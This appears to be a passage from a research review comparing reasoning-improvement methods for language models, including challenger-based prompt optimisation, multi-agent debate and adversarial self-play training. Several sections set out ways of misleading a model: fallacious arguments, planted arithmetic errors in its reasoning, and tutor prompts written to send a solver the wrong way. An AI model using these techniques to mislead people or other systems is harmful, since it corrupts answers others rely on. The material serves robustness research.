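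Chen and colleagues don't state whether they kept the questions the loop ran on separate from the test questions. An overlap could not have leaked answers into the prompt, but it could have produced instructions that suit those particular questions and help less on others. It is also unclear whether they ran a separate loop for each question.

The token counts are ambiguous evidence about whether each question had its own loop. Chen and colleagues report only a graph of average tokens per question, in which CAP-CoT used more than ordinary prompting and far fewer than tree search or debate. They attribute the extra tokens to the challenger and the feedback agent. If each question had its own loop, three cycles would take nine calls to the three roles, plus any calls for editing the prompts and one for the final answer. That is at least twice as many calls as self-consistency makes for its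 five chains. If 1,000 questions shared one prompt, the loop would add almost nothing to the average. The reported average lies somewhere between these two cases, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they divided the loop's tokens among the questions.

The natural baseline for CAP-CoT depends on how it is used. If it runs a loop for each question, it should be compared with a larger majority vote that uses the same number of tokens. If it produces one reusable prompt, it should be compared with other prompt optimisers. PromptAgent is the only closely comparable optimiser in the experiments, and Chen and colleagues don't describe how they ran it or which training questions it used. They did not include GEPA.

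### Could any feedback have worked?

Other research on prompt optimisation gives some reason to doubt that the flawed chains themselves cause the gain. Melcer and colleagues, who found no significant loss from putting wrong answers in the feedback, also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to improve its prompt without giving it any questions or answers. This raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions and on arithmetic with invented operations, but not on logic puzzles. Asking the model only to rephrase the prompt had no effect. On the arithmetic and the puzzles, feedback based on real attempts worked better than the request to improve the prompt.

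They also trained a critic alongside the solver, a setup closer to CAP-CoT. The critic judged the solver's answers, and the system revised the prompts of both. Wrong answers in the training data again did no significant harm. When the system accepted every new prompt untested, accuracy on the logic puzzles was lower with a critic that gave scores from 0 to 100 than with direct comparison to the answer key. This critic never wrote wrong solutions, so the result isn't direct evidence against a challenger. But it does suggest that assuming a second role has helped because its comments are specific is risky.

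Feedback can also lower accuracy when the solver has made no mistake. In one *STEVE* experiment, a single round of feedback on failed questions raised accuracy considerably, while a round on correctly answered questions lowered it sharply. GPT-4o-mini solved 82.5% of the MATH problems with CAP-CoT's starting prompt, so on similar questions about five in six of the chains the feedback agent reads would lead to correct answers.

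This fits the argument that CAP-CoT needs a challenger for the questions its solver gets right, and it would explain why feedback alone added only 1.3 points. Chen and colleagues could have checked this by running the loop separately on questions the solver had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong, but they report only the combined result.

### Do reasoning prompts still help current models?

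Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no models trained for long reasoning. All four of their models date from an earlier generation, in which a prompt could still make a large difference to how carefully a model worked. CAP-CoT improved on ordinary prompting by 9.1 points with GPT-4o-mini and by nearly as much, 8.6 points, with the stronger GPT-4o. The gain may not carry over to a model that already checks its work.

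The most relevant evidence comes from *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), which tested five recent downloadable models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6, on programming, chess puzzles and competition mathematics. The study used GEPA to tune a step-by-step prompt for each subject, with 50 questions for training, 50 for choosing the best version and 200 others for the final test. The tuned prompts changed average accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.5 points compared with a plain description of the task.

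GEPA added almost nothing, even though it had access to the correct answers, which CAP-CoT does not use. In mathematics it could not improve on the starting prompt, so Leins and colleagues used a handwritten one. They tuned the other prompts only with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and tuning for each model separately might have worked better.

The results for the programming prompt also show how much an apparent gain depends on the starting point. During tuning, accuracy on the validation questions rose from 20% to 82%, partly because the new prompt specified the required input and output formats. On the test questions, none of the tuned prompts beat the plain task description by more than 1.5 points.

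Ariel and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, a step-by-step prompt scored only 2.7 points higher than a request for the final answer alone. When they cut the direct answer short after a few words, the gap grew to 16.0 points. Written reasoning still helped, but the model was already writing most of it without being told to.

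Detailed rules can even hinder a model. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested a prompt that tells the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense and show all its arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, however, these rules prevented a mistake by GPT-4o. Christina invites 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't come, so she needs 12 bags. With a simple step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o reduced the guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave 9 bags.

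On 100 problems, the rules raised accuracy from 91% to 93% with GPT-4o-mini and from 93% to 97% with GPT-4o. They lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 96.36% to 94.00% on 1,317 problems, because the model began to interpret questions too literally. The samples for the older models are small, and Khan dates the GPT-5 version ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is uncertain which model he tested. CAP-CoT's instructions also differ from these rules, since they mostly call for checks and don't forbid common sense.

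A weak baseline can make a new prompting method look better than it is. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Mathstral-7B, a small model specialised for mathematics, solved at most 74.2% of GSM8K problems with worked examples from the dataset in its prompt. It solved 83.8% with only the question and 86.1% with "Let's think step by step" added. A new method that reached 84% would have beaten the worked-example baseline by almost ten points while still doing worse than the step-by-step prompt. CAP-CoT's GSM8K baseline for GPT-4o-mini, 90.9%, is at least close to the 91% that Khan measured with a simple step-by-step prompt.

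The decline has exceptions. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on one level of a spatial reasoning test from 10.2% to 42.7%, but lowered the older Qwen2.5-7B's score by 15.6 points. On the hardest level, many models did worse with the prompt because their reasoning interfered with the required answer format.

Prompts can still matter a great deal on some tasks, but a gain of 8 or 9 points with GPT-4o is weak evidence of how much a current model would improve. I expect CAP-CoT to add little on school and competition mathematics, where recent models make few mistakes and already do much of the checking that its instructions require.

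### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no independent replication of CAP-CoT is known, nor any later paper that uses it as a baseline. Chen and colleagues do not link to code. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of autonomous AI systems, lists the paper among its references.

A replication could settle most of the open questions by changing only what the feedback agent reads:

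| Material for the feedback agent | What the version would test |
|---|---|
| The solver's prompt alone | Whether rewriting the instructions is enough |
| The solver's chain | Whether criticism helps |
| The solver's chain and a second honest chain | Whether any comparison helps |
| The solver's chain and a flawed chain about another question | Whether the extra text works as a placebo |
| The solver's chain and a flawed chain from a frozen challenger | Whether a relevant error helps |
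| The solver's chain and a flawed chain from an adapting challenger | Whether tailoring the errors helps |

Every version should start from the same solver prompt and use the same number of tokens for optimisation. Researchers should refine the prompt on questions separate from the test questions, as Leins and colleagues did, and repeat the whole optimisation several times, because two runs can produce quite different prompts. They should also include a solver that keeps its starting prompt and uses the same number of tokens for a majority vote.

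The tests should use current models and problems those models still often get wrong. With 200 test questions, a score near 85% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so detecting an effect as small as 3.4 points would take a larger set or results pooled over several models. The researchers could then reword the test questions, or plant wrong steps in the solver's reasoning, to see whether the refined prompt also makes the solver harder to mislead.

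If a second chain without planted errors worked as well as a flawed one, designers could drop the challenger and its prompt and avoid the risk of teaching the solver a false rule. They would have a good reason to keep the extra role if only the adapting challenger helped.

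## Opponents that argue with the solver while it answers

In multi-agent debate, the solver reads other agents' reasoning about the question it is answering, then decides whether to change its answer. These agents can be copies of the solver or different models. CAP-CoT's solver, by contrast, never reads the flawed chains. An opponent in a debate can correct a mistake the solver has just made, whereas a refined prompt can only make mistakes less likely. But the solver may also read wrong answers to the current question, the kind of material that lowered accuracy in experiments by Nam and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues.

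### Peers who revise and debaters who face a judge

Many studies follow a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer, which may repeat its old one.
3. After a fixed number of such rounds, a majority vote over the latest answers decides.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write a single revision as

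g(i, t) ~ L_i(P(q, o(i, t), g(i, t − 1)))

Here q is the question, g(i, t) is agent i's response in round t, and o(i, t) contains the other agents' responses from the previous round. P is the debate prompt that combines these texts, L_i is the model behind agent i, and ~ means the response is sampled. The prompt contains instructions to use the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice", examine all the solutions and give an updated answer.

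Suppose three agents work on the problem about Roger's tennis balls, where the right answer is 11. If two answer 11 and one answers 10, a vote gives the right answer, and debate can only make the result wrong, by persuading one of the two to accept the flawed reasoning. If two answer 10, the vote is wrong, and debate helps if the third agent persuades one of them to switch. So with three agents and two possible answers, debate beats a vote on the first answers only if it overturns more wrong majorities than right ones.

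The wrong reasoning in these debates usually consists of the agents' own mistakes. Some designers tell one agent to disagree, which makes it a challenger that argues directly with the solver.

In a debate before a judge, each debater defends an assigned answer, and the judge reads both sides and decides. In a debater prompt from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), two debaters argue over possible errors in a model's response. Each has to propose two to four concrete checks that would settle the dispute, such as looking for a contradiction or an unmet requirement. The judge sees the arguments but not the debaters' private reasoning.

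Researchers developed this form of debate so that a judge could assess answers it could not produce or verify alone. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. Later work narrowed the claim. According to Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Results on other tasks were mixed, and extra turns brought no significant benefit. Wynn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a judge often chose a false answer that one agent gave with confidence and emotion over a true answer that another gave calmly.

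Debaters seem to help a judge most when they know something it doesn't. CAP-CoT's solver and challenger have no such difference in knowledge.

### Debate against a vote

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with self-consistency on 23 downloadable models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In each debate, three copies of a model argued over three rounds, producing nine responses. Self-consistency, the control, used nine independent responses. Both methods answered the same 100 problems from each benchmark, and the table gives averages over the models.

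| Benchmark | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three benchmarks where the models had room to improve. The vote gained just as much on two of them and more on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The comparison favored debate because it equalized only the number of responses. Debaters also have to read each other's solutions, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote and took 1.6 times as long. With that many tokens, the vote could have used about 30 responses instead of nine.

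Two technical faults distorted the first results. Some transcripts grew too long for the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, and the agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. This made debate look 1.84 points worse than voting. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected tests with larger windows, the gap was 0.06 points. The other fault favored debate. On a set of very hard science questions, a limit on response length cut off many of the independent solutions before they reached an answer, so debate appeared to lead by 3.2 points. With a higher limit, debate trailed by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. Researchers therefore need to check for empty and truncated answers before attributing a debate result to the arguments.

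*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports an experiment in which larger teams did no better. Ten copies of a small model answered problems from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school problems with large, unusual ones. In the debate condition, each agent revised its answer twice, each time after reading the other nine agents' reasoning. In the self-correction condition, the agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. In a third condition, the agents read solutions to unrelated problems. All three conditions ended in a vote.

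| Model | One agent | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |

Ministral's collapse is the extreme case. On difficult MMLU questions, the same model scored 62.0% with debate and 65.3% with self-correction. Self-correction also used multiple agents here, so its 48.3% score does not show how well one agent does by checking its own work. But across all the tests, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and never significantly beat it.

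The condition with unrelated solutions serves as a placebo control, which the CAP-CoT experiments lacked. Qwen did better after reading solutions to other problems than after reading its peers' arguments about the problem it was solving. Most of its large gain over a single agent must therefore have come from answering again and voting. The unrelated solutions may still have helped, though, by showing useful arithmetic methods.

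In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) gave three methods the same limit of 960 written tokens per question. One method wrote a single chain of reasoning, another took a vote over three chains, and the third had two agents debate before a moderator gave the verdict. Across two models and two datasets, debate scored highest in one of the four combinations. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with voting. Although the limit was the same, it wrote a median of 518 tokens in debate and 26 when voting.

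On GSM8K, the same model scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting. The debate split 960 tokens among seven turns, with at most 192 for an opening solution, while each voting chain could use 320. The tighter limit on opening solutions may explain part of debate's lower score.

Other equal-budget comparisons have been less one-sided. Qian cites a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which the better method depended on the size of the budget.

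### Right answers given up

Wynn and colleagues compared the accuracy of majority votes before and after two rounds of debate, using teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 combinations of team and benchmark, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes were small, but a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU. Even a team with a majority of strong agents, two GPT and one Mistral, fell from 82.8% to 80.8% on the same benchmark. Debate helped some teams, such as one GPT agent with two Llama agents, which rose from 88.4% to 92.8% on GSM8K.

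During these debates, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling a solver to value correctness does little if it cannot tell which argument is correct. When Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, changes from right to wrong did not fall significantly and in many cases increased.

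Following the majority is only part of the problem. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, Ministral agents that had a right answer on GSM-Hard abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers, yet only 26.5% of all agents adopted the most common answer. The additional reasoning apparently disrupted their own calculations. Ministral's team failed with debate but succeeded with self-correction in 100 cases. In 96 of them, at least one agent had the right answer before the debate, and in 56 a majority did.

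On the difficult MMLU questions, by contrast, agents adopted the most common answer between 70.2% and 85.5% of the time, depending on the model. Agreement is then weak evidence of correctness. Qwen's teams reached 90.1% agreement after debate, but only 60.7% of their answers were correct.

A solver may change its answer even when no opponent argues against it. Hu and colleagues took 127 questions on which all three of Llama's votes had agreed, and asked the model to give one reason its answer might be wrong and decide whether to change it. It changed all 127 answers, 66 of which had been right. The wording of the request may have pushed it towards changing, and Hu and colleagues did not test asking for a reason the answer might be right.

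### How well models resist a fallacy

In these debates, a solver may change its answer because of an argument, because of the number of agents that disagree, or because it was unsure from the start. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, introduce LoFa, a benchmark that tries to isolate the argument. It contains 1,952 factual questions and about ten misleading arguments for each, one for each of ten kinds of fallacy. The test has three steps:

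1. The model answers the question. The test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model reads a bare false claim, such as that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. If it accepts the claim, the test ends.
3. The model reads up to three fallacious arguments for the same claim and answers the original question again after each.

One argument reasons that sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so silicon must be the main element in the crust. The right answer is oxygen. Resistance after k arguments is

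LFR@k = (valid cases not answered wrongly after k arguments) / (valid cases)

The score counts only valid cases, meaning those in which the model passed the first two steps. If 80 of 100 questions are valid and the model still avoids the wrong answer on 60 of them after three arguments, LFR@3 is 75%.

Average resistance after three arguments rose from about 60% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) to 77% for the largest (405 billion). DeepSeek-V3 reached 89%. Size helped much less against equivocation, which shifts between two meanings of a word. The largest Llama model resisted it in only 29.4% of cases, compared with 93.0% for circular reasoning. GPT-4 was instead weak against appeals to authority, which it resisted in only 39.2% of cases on one of the four question sets.

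Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies on that set by 7 to 13 points, but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by 1.9 points. Written reasoning seems to help a model find a bad inference, but it helps little if the model accepts a false source at the start.

LoFa does not completely isolate the effect of faulty logic, because its generated arguments also use invented facts, so a model may have reasoned well from false evidence. The model also saw only one side, whereas in a debate another agent might point out the fallacy. Shen and colleagues tested models that are now old, and current ones may resist better. Even so, the results show that a solver can answer correctly, keep its answer when plainly contradicted, and still abandon it when given an argument against it.

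### Wrong majorities overturned

Debate also corrects errors. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, agents changed their answers for the better in 7.6% of agent-problem pairs and for the worse in 4.0%. Wynn and colleagues, who tested fewer and mostly older models, found more harmful changes than helpful ones. In the Ferreira experiments, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. A different model may lack the blind spots that identical copies share.

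*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that overturning a wrong consensus was uncommon but contributed more to accuracy than any other kind of change. It also found that weaker models were poor at judging other agents' reasoning, which fits the results for mixed teams in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Compared with a vote over nine responses from the same models, debate scored 0.44 points higher for teams of three strong models and 2.87 points lower for teams of one middling and two weak models.

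Across all 80 three-model teams, debate scored 1.04 points lower than the vote. Debate did repair some answers, but a vote achieved at least as much without those repairs. Larger teams, made up of four different models with the weakest included twice, beat the matching vote by 2.8 points on MMLU. That was the only significant win among 20 combinations of team type and benchmark, and it could have been due to chance.

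Debate may help more when the arguments are better targeted. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), agents gave each other targeted advice instead of only exchanging solutions. On questions that at least two of the four agents initially got wrong, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.13 points over ordinary debate. A vote using the same amount of compute would be a stronger baseline than ordinary debate.

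Simply telling an agent to disagree seems to have little effect on the other agent's choice. Qian had current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B, discuss 50 opinion questions, and the models kept their initial choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In another test, Qian privately told one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent then expressed strong agreement in 6.3% of cases, down from 50.0% in ordinary discussion. But that agent changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

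These questions had no right answer, so the stability could reflect good judgment or stubbornness, and the models might behave differently on mathematics. The result still weakens the case for a challenger that is instructed to argue, because an opponent that rarely changes a solver's choice will rarely correct it. Agents did switch their choice in 55% to 100% of cases when they strongly agreed with another agent's objection. In one example, the objection raised a point missing from the agent's reasoning. Qian therefore recommends giving agents different information or tools instead of relying on different attitudes.

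Ferreira and colleagues also found little value in assigned attitudes. They gave small models characters from a list of 50, including a sceptic who always argues against the majority. Teams with the most varied characters averaged 81.9% on the four benchmarks, compared with 84.4% for debate without characters.

### When the opponent is worth its cost

An opponent at answer time is most likely to help when it knows something the solver doesn't, for example because it has a document the solver lacks or is a different, equally strong model. If both are copies of one model with the same information, it is usually better to use the tokens to generate more independent chains of reasoning and take a vote.

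A vote can also help decide when to debate. Hu and colleagues found that debate improved on voting only for questions where all three votes differed. For Llama on MuSiQue, there were 74 such questions, and debate corrected 16 wrong answers and made 2 right answers wrong. On the other 226 questions, it made four more answers wrong than it corrected. The gain was smaller for Ministral, whose three votes all differed on 93 questions. Debate corrected 14 of those answers and made 9 wrong.

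Using debate only for these questions raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. The rule also missed 31 of the 47 wrong votes that debate corrected for Llama, because at least two votes agreed on those questions. Always choosing the right method for each question would have raised accuracy by about 14 points with either model. Debate can therefore solve problems that voting cannot, but no low-compute signal yet identifies them.

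When a debate does go ahead, one exchange is usually enough, and later ones mostly add text for the agents to read. In ten mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues followed for longer, average accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, and was 87.0% after four.

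## Self-play training in which one model both misleads and solves

A debate doesn't change the solver's weights, so the solver has to face an opponent again on the next question. Reinforcement learning can instead change the weights so that the solver resists misleading text. In self-play, one model alternates between two roles. It gets a reward as challenger when its text makes the solver fail, and as solver when it reaches the right answer despite that text. As the solver becomes harder to mislead, the challenger has to find new ways to mislead it.

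*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) plants errors in the solver's reasoning, and *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds misleading hints to the question. Both methods base rewards only on whether the solver's final answer matches the answer key.

### How the training scores each attempt

Both methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same question, and a program gives each attempt a reward R, normally 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of attempt i measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

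A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

Here std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, so a rare success gets more weight.

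GRPO also limits how far a single group can change the model. For each token, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With δ at 0.2, training gains nothing further from making a token in a successful attempt more than 20% likelier before the model makes new attempts.

If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the weights stay as they are. When the solver succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

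1 − (1 − p)^G

A solver that succeeds 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 47% chance in 64. A solver that the challenger always defeats learns nothing, so a challenger can be too effective. A group of attempts with a single success isn't much better, because training reinforces everything in that attempt, including steps that had nothing to do with its success.

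### An error planted in the solver's own chain

Li and colleagues call their method GASP, for Guided Adversarial Self-Play. (The paper *GASP* (2026) uses the same acronym for a different method, in which a coding model writes easier and then harder variants of a difficult problem.) The training works as follows:

1. The system takes 7,500 problems from the training part of the MATH dataset and keeps those that the model solves in all four of four attempts.
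2. The model writes a correct chain for one of these problems. The system cuts the chain at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, and sets aside roughly the next tenth as a window.
3. The challenger, which Li and colleagues call the polluter, rewrites the window so that it contains a false mathematical statement.
4. The solver receives the question, the correct beginning and the corrupted window, and continues from there.
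5. If the final answer is right, the solver earns 1 and the challenger 0. If it is wrong, the challenger earns 1 and the solver 0.

The roles share one set of weights. The system makes five updates for the solver, then five for the challenger, and so on.

The challenger's prompt gives it much less freedom than CAP-CoT's does. It has to edit the window in place, and if the text contains any numbers, it must create the error by changing them, such as by turning 10 − 1 = 9 into 10 − 1 = 8. It may not state a final answer or suggest that anything is wrong. In the problem about Roger's tennis balls, "2 cans of 3 make 6 new balls" might become "2 cans of 3 make 8 new balls". A solver that relies on this line will answer 13. To get the correct answer, 11, it has to redo the multiplication.

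The solver normally gets these problems right, so a wrong answer was probably caused by the corruption. The selection also makes easy problems useful, because a problem the model always solves can produce both successes and failures once it contains a planted error.

### Repairs in the solver's own words

Early in training, the solver rarely recovered, so most groups had no success to learn from. Li and colleagues dealt with this by adding repair guidance. The model sees the correct window and the corrupted one side by side and writes a repair of one to four sentences that could follow the corrupted text. For Roger, it might write, "But 2 cans of 3 balls is 6 balls, so he has 6 new ones." The repair must not mention that there were two versions. Training then makes this repair more likely when the model sees only the corrupted version:

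J = J_GRPO + λ log π(w | s)

Here s consists of the question, the beginning of the chain and the corrupted window, w is the repair, and π(w | s) is the probability that the model writes w after s. The weight λ was 0.04 for the largest model and 0.07 for the others, and it fell to zero towards the end of training.

Li and colleagues also tried repairs written by GPT-5, a much stronger model. These were often correct, but the solver was less likely to write them itself. A derivation in the paper suggests why this matters. It estimates how much one small training step on a repair improves the solver's success rate:

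ΔJ ≈ η ω π(w | s) Q ‖∇ log π(w | s)‖²

Here η is the step size, ω is the weight on the repair, and Q is the chance of a right answer once the solver has written the repair. The last factor measures how sensitive the repair's log-probability is to the model's weights. All else equal, a repair that the solver is ten times as likely to write brings ten times the improvement. For example, a training step that raises a repair's probability by a tenth would take it from 10% to 11%, but a repair that started at 0.1% would only reach 0.11%.

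The derivation is less convincing for whole sentences than for single choices. Even if a model gives each word a probability of one half, an exact 50-word repair has a probability below one in a hundred trillion, so the estimated improvement is tiny whoever wrote it. The derivation assumes that a training step has little effect on differently worded repairs, but that effect may matter most in practice.

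The experiments are better evidence. Training Qwen3-8B on its own repairs raised recoverability to 98.7%, compared with 66.9% when it trained on GPT-5's. Training on GPT-5's repairs also changed the model's internal activations more and caused a larger drop in its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

A small maze experiment illustrates the general value of guidance. Li and colleagues trained a simple agent to reach a goal from one starting point, then placed it in a misleading corridor. When rewarded only for reaching the goal, the agent wandered for a long time and partly forgot its original route. When it also imitated its own successful returns to that route, it soon learned to get back and kept what it already knew.

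### What GASP improved

The table shows the results, in percent, for Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models. GPT-5 wrote the planted errors for the recoverability test, so the trained solver had not practised against that challenger.

| Test | Before training | Self-play, no guidance | GPT-5's repairs | Own repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on GSM8K | 84.9 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.7 |
| Recoverability on GSM8K | 14.7 | 44.4 | 66.9 | 98.7 |
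| Finding and explaining the first error, mathematics | 18.2 | 26.9 | 40.7 | 95.1 |
| Finding and explaining the first error, code | 13.5 | 21.4 | 32.5 | 91.6 |
| Altered questions from CommonsenseQA | 22.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 96.3 |
| Correcting its own wrong answers on GSM8K | 4.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10.7 |

The three smaller models followed the same pattern. Their recoverability rose from 12–14% to 96–99%, and their clean accuracy rose by 4.5 to 11.6 points.

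The last row matters as much as the second. After training, the solver recovered from nearly every planted error, but when told to correct one of its own wrong solutions, it succeeded only 10.7% of the time. Part of this gap is a selection effect, since the questions it still gets wrong after training are the hard ones. But a planted slip such as 2 × 3 = 8 also contradicts something the model has learned, whereas its own errors often come from gaps in its learning. Practice on planted errors seems to help only a little with correcting its own.

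The tests of recoverability, error-finding and altered questions mostly used problems that the solver had answered correctly in all four clean attempts. This filter helps distinguish a solver that was misled from one that couldn't solve the problem. But it also removes problems at the edge of the solver's ability, where real errors are most likely and a suspicious step is hardest to check. The 98.7% therefore describes how well the solver keeps answers it could already find. On the whole of GSM8K, recoverability rose from 7.2% to 85.7%, which is 8 points below the trained model's clean accuracy.

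Li and colleagues did not include a model that had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the rise in clean accuracy from 84.9% to 93.7% can't be credited to the challenger. Ordinary reinforcement learning also improves recovery from errors. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), researchers changed one digit in the last intermediate step of 193 correct chains. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model reached the right answer in 42.9% to 52.6% of cases across training runs. A model whose weights were artificially changed in a way that mainly lengthened its reasoning did so in at most 17.9%.

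### How brittle were the models to begin with?

GASP's starting scores are surprisingly low. Its planted errors led Qwen3-8B to a wrong answer in 85% of cases, whereas Jia and Mu found a rate of 3.9% when they tested a different model on GSM8K.

The recoverability test comes from Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They interrupted a model's correct reasoning with a passage of its own reasoning about an unrelated question and measured how often it recovered. They tested three of the models that Li and colleagues later trained. One set contained only questions that all 15 models in the study could solve every time, and they drew another set separately for each model.

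| Model | Recoverability before GASP | Li and Goyal, shared questions | Li and Goyal, separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 60.6% | 38.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 82.4% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |

A passage about another question is probably easier to dismiss than a false line about the current one. But in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) planted wrong steps and made-up mathematical facts, and nine open models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mostly recovered. For the great majority of problems, at least five of eight continuations were right. Larger models did better, and early errors did more damage than late ones.

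The most likely explanation for the difference is the length limit on the models' answers. von Recum and colleagues found that recovering from a disruption could more than triple the length of a reasoning chain. Li and Goyal allowed 32,000 tokens, but Li and colleagues cut off each continuation after 1,024 tokens during GASP's training, which is very short for a model that often double-checks its work. They don't state the limit for the tests. If it was the same, many of the early failures may have been unfinished answers, and the training may have partly taught the models to make a short repair and finish in time. A tight limit would also explain why Qwen3-8B solved only 84.9% of clean GSM8K problems, slightly fewer than the older Mathstral-7B solved with a simple step-by-step prompt in the experiments by Pushkin and colleagues.

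Before training, DeepScaleR-1.5B solved 39.2% of all the GSM8K problems with small changes of wording, but only 25.6% of those whose original version it could solve reliably. This is hard to explain, because removing the hard problems should have raised the score. GASP probably does make these models better at repairing planted errors, since every comparison shows an improvement, but the jump from 14.7% to 98.7% almost certainly overstates the gain.

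### Misleading hints beside the question

Seirênes leaves the solver's reasoning alone and changes what it reads before it starts. The name is Greek for the Sirens, whose songs lured sailors off course. For each training question, the system goes through three stages:

1. The solver makes eight attempts at the plain question.
2. The challenger writes two hints that are meant to send the solver the wrong way.
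3. The solver makes eight attempts with each hint added to the question.

The challenger's prompt gives it the role of an "adversarial math tutor". The challenger must write a short hint that fits the problem and mixes real insight with bad guidance, without revealing the answer or including anything obviously false. The prompt recommends familiar mistakes, such as relying too much on symmetry or treating a special case as typical. The solver's prompt includes a mild warning, introducing the text as a hint that might help "or not".

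One of the printed hints concerns the smallest possible value of x² + 16y² when 3x + 4y = 10. It recommends the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is the right tool, but applies it wrongly:

(3x + 4y)² ≤ (x² + 16y²)(3² + 4²)

This would make the minimum 100 / 25, or 4. The inequality is true, but the two sides can never be equal here. Since 16y² is the square of 4y, the second bracket should be 3² + 1², which gives the correct minimum of 10, at x = 3 and y = 1/4. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had solved the problem without the hint. When given the hint, it tried the suggested point, got 2500/169, or nearly 15, and then wrote that this equals 4.

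The challenger's reward for a hint is the solver's success rate on the plain question minus its success rate with the hint:

R_hint = p(clean) − p(hint)

Suppose the solver gets seven of eight plain attempts right and only two of eight with the hint. The reward is 7/8 − 2/8 = 5/8. If the solver gets only one of eight plain attempts right, a hint that ruins every attempt earns 1/8, and one that accidentally raises the number of correct attempts to three earns −2/8. If the solver never gets the question right, no hint can earn more than zero. The challenger therefore gains little from questions the solver usually fails and gains most from misleading it on questions it usually gets right. GASP needs a separate filter for this because its challenger earns a full point for any failure.

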